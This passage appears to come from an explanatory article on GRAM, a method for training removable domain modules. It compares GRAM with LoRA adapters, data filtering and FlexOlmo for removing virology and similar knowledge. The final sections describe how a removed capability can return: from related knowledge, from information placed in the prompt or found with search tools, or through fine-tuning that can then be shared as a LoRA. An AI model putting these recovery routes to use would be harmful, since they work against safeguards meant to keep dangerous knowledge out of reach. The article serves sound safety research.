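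The clearest evidence about removal comes from experiments on children's stories that varied how often text on four special topics changed the core. When that text never changed the core, switching off the modules left a compute ratio of 0.69 on those topics, which rose to 0.78 after retraining. When it always did, the ratio was 0.89 before retraining and 0.97 after. The modules were equally easy to remove in both cases, but in the second the core had also learned the topics. Some of the difference reflects a better core, whose ratio on ordinary stories was 0.90 in the first case and 0.97 in the second.

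Roland and colleagues got similar results when they replaced GRAM's modules with LoRA adapters but kept its training method, so LoRA is not inherently bad at holding knowledge of a restricted domain. Attaching an adapter to an ordinary backbone is a problem because the backbone has usually been trained on text about the domain already.

GRAM has a clear advantage when labels are missing. In one test, only half the training text had a domain label. Filtering and LoRA had to treat the rest as ordinary text, so sensitive material entered the backbone. The compute ratio on removed domains was 0.85 for both methods but 0.60 for GRAM, although its core had trained on the same unlabelled text. Roland and colleagues think that once a module has started to specialise, it absorbs most of what the model learns from similar text, but they have not yet tested this directly.

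GRAM also handles users with several permissions better than LoRA does. Turning on all four modules did not harm GRAM's predictions, whereas adding several LoRA adapters together generally did. The harm was greater in Fleshman and colleagues' work, where combining two adapters instead of using one raised Gemma's perplexity from 3.1 to 588.

Detaching an ordinary adapter reliably removes the influence of its data, but switching off a GRAM module does not, even if it makes the capability hard to regain. In the experiments on virology and the other real domains, half of the training batches from those domains also updated the core. A hospital that must delete a patient's records would do better with an adapter trained after the backbone, while a developer worried about misuse of virology has more reason to choose GRAM or a filtered backbone.

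FlexOlmo, a 2025 system from the Allen Institute for AI, is closer to an adapter library. Each data owner trains a module, called an expert, alongside a shared public model, and users can later include or exclude any expert without more training. Excluding an expert removes its owner's data, but any knowledge of the same subject in the public model remains.

### How a missing domain can come back

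A model may be able to rebuild a missing domain from related knowledge. Virology overlaps with the biology needed to make vaccines, and a model that has learned about cells, proteins and laboratory methods has much of what it needs to learn the rest. Roland and colleagues accept that when a restricted capability overlaps heavily with a desired one, no method may separate them cleanly. Their largest models did not seem to recover the missing domains from general text, but these had 5 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Roland and colleagues also measured how well the models predicted text, which may not show whether a model could answer a practical question by reasoning.

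A model can also get missing knowledge from its prompt. *Deep Ignorance* found that models trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. Filtering kept the facts out of the weights but left the models able to understand them. Some biological models pretrained without certain data have regained part of the missing ability after further training.

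Removal can still make misuse harder. Collecting hundreds of millions of tokens of specialised text and training on them successfully is much harder than finding a good prompt. Roland and colleagues expect even filtered models to partly recover with enough data and computation, and designed their test around an attacker with little of either. *Bits That Count* makes a related point about safety testing, that a model with hidden dangerous knowledge poses a very different risk from one that lacks it.

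How long a removed capability stays harder to restore depends on who controls the weights. A company that hosts its own model can watch for suspicious fine-tuning and refuse it. If the weights are public, only one person has to do the full retraining. That person can publish the result as a LoRA, and everyone else can restore the capability by downloading a small file.
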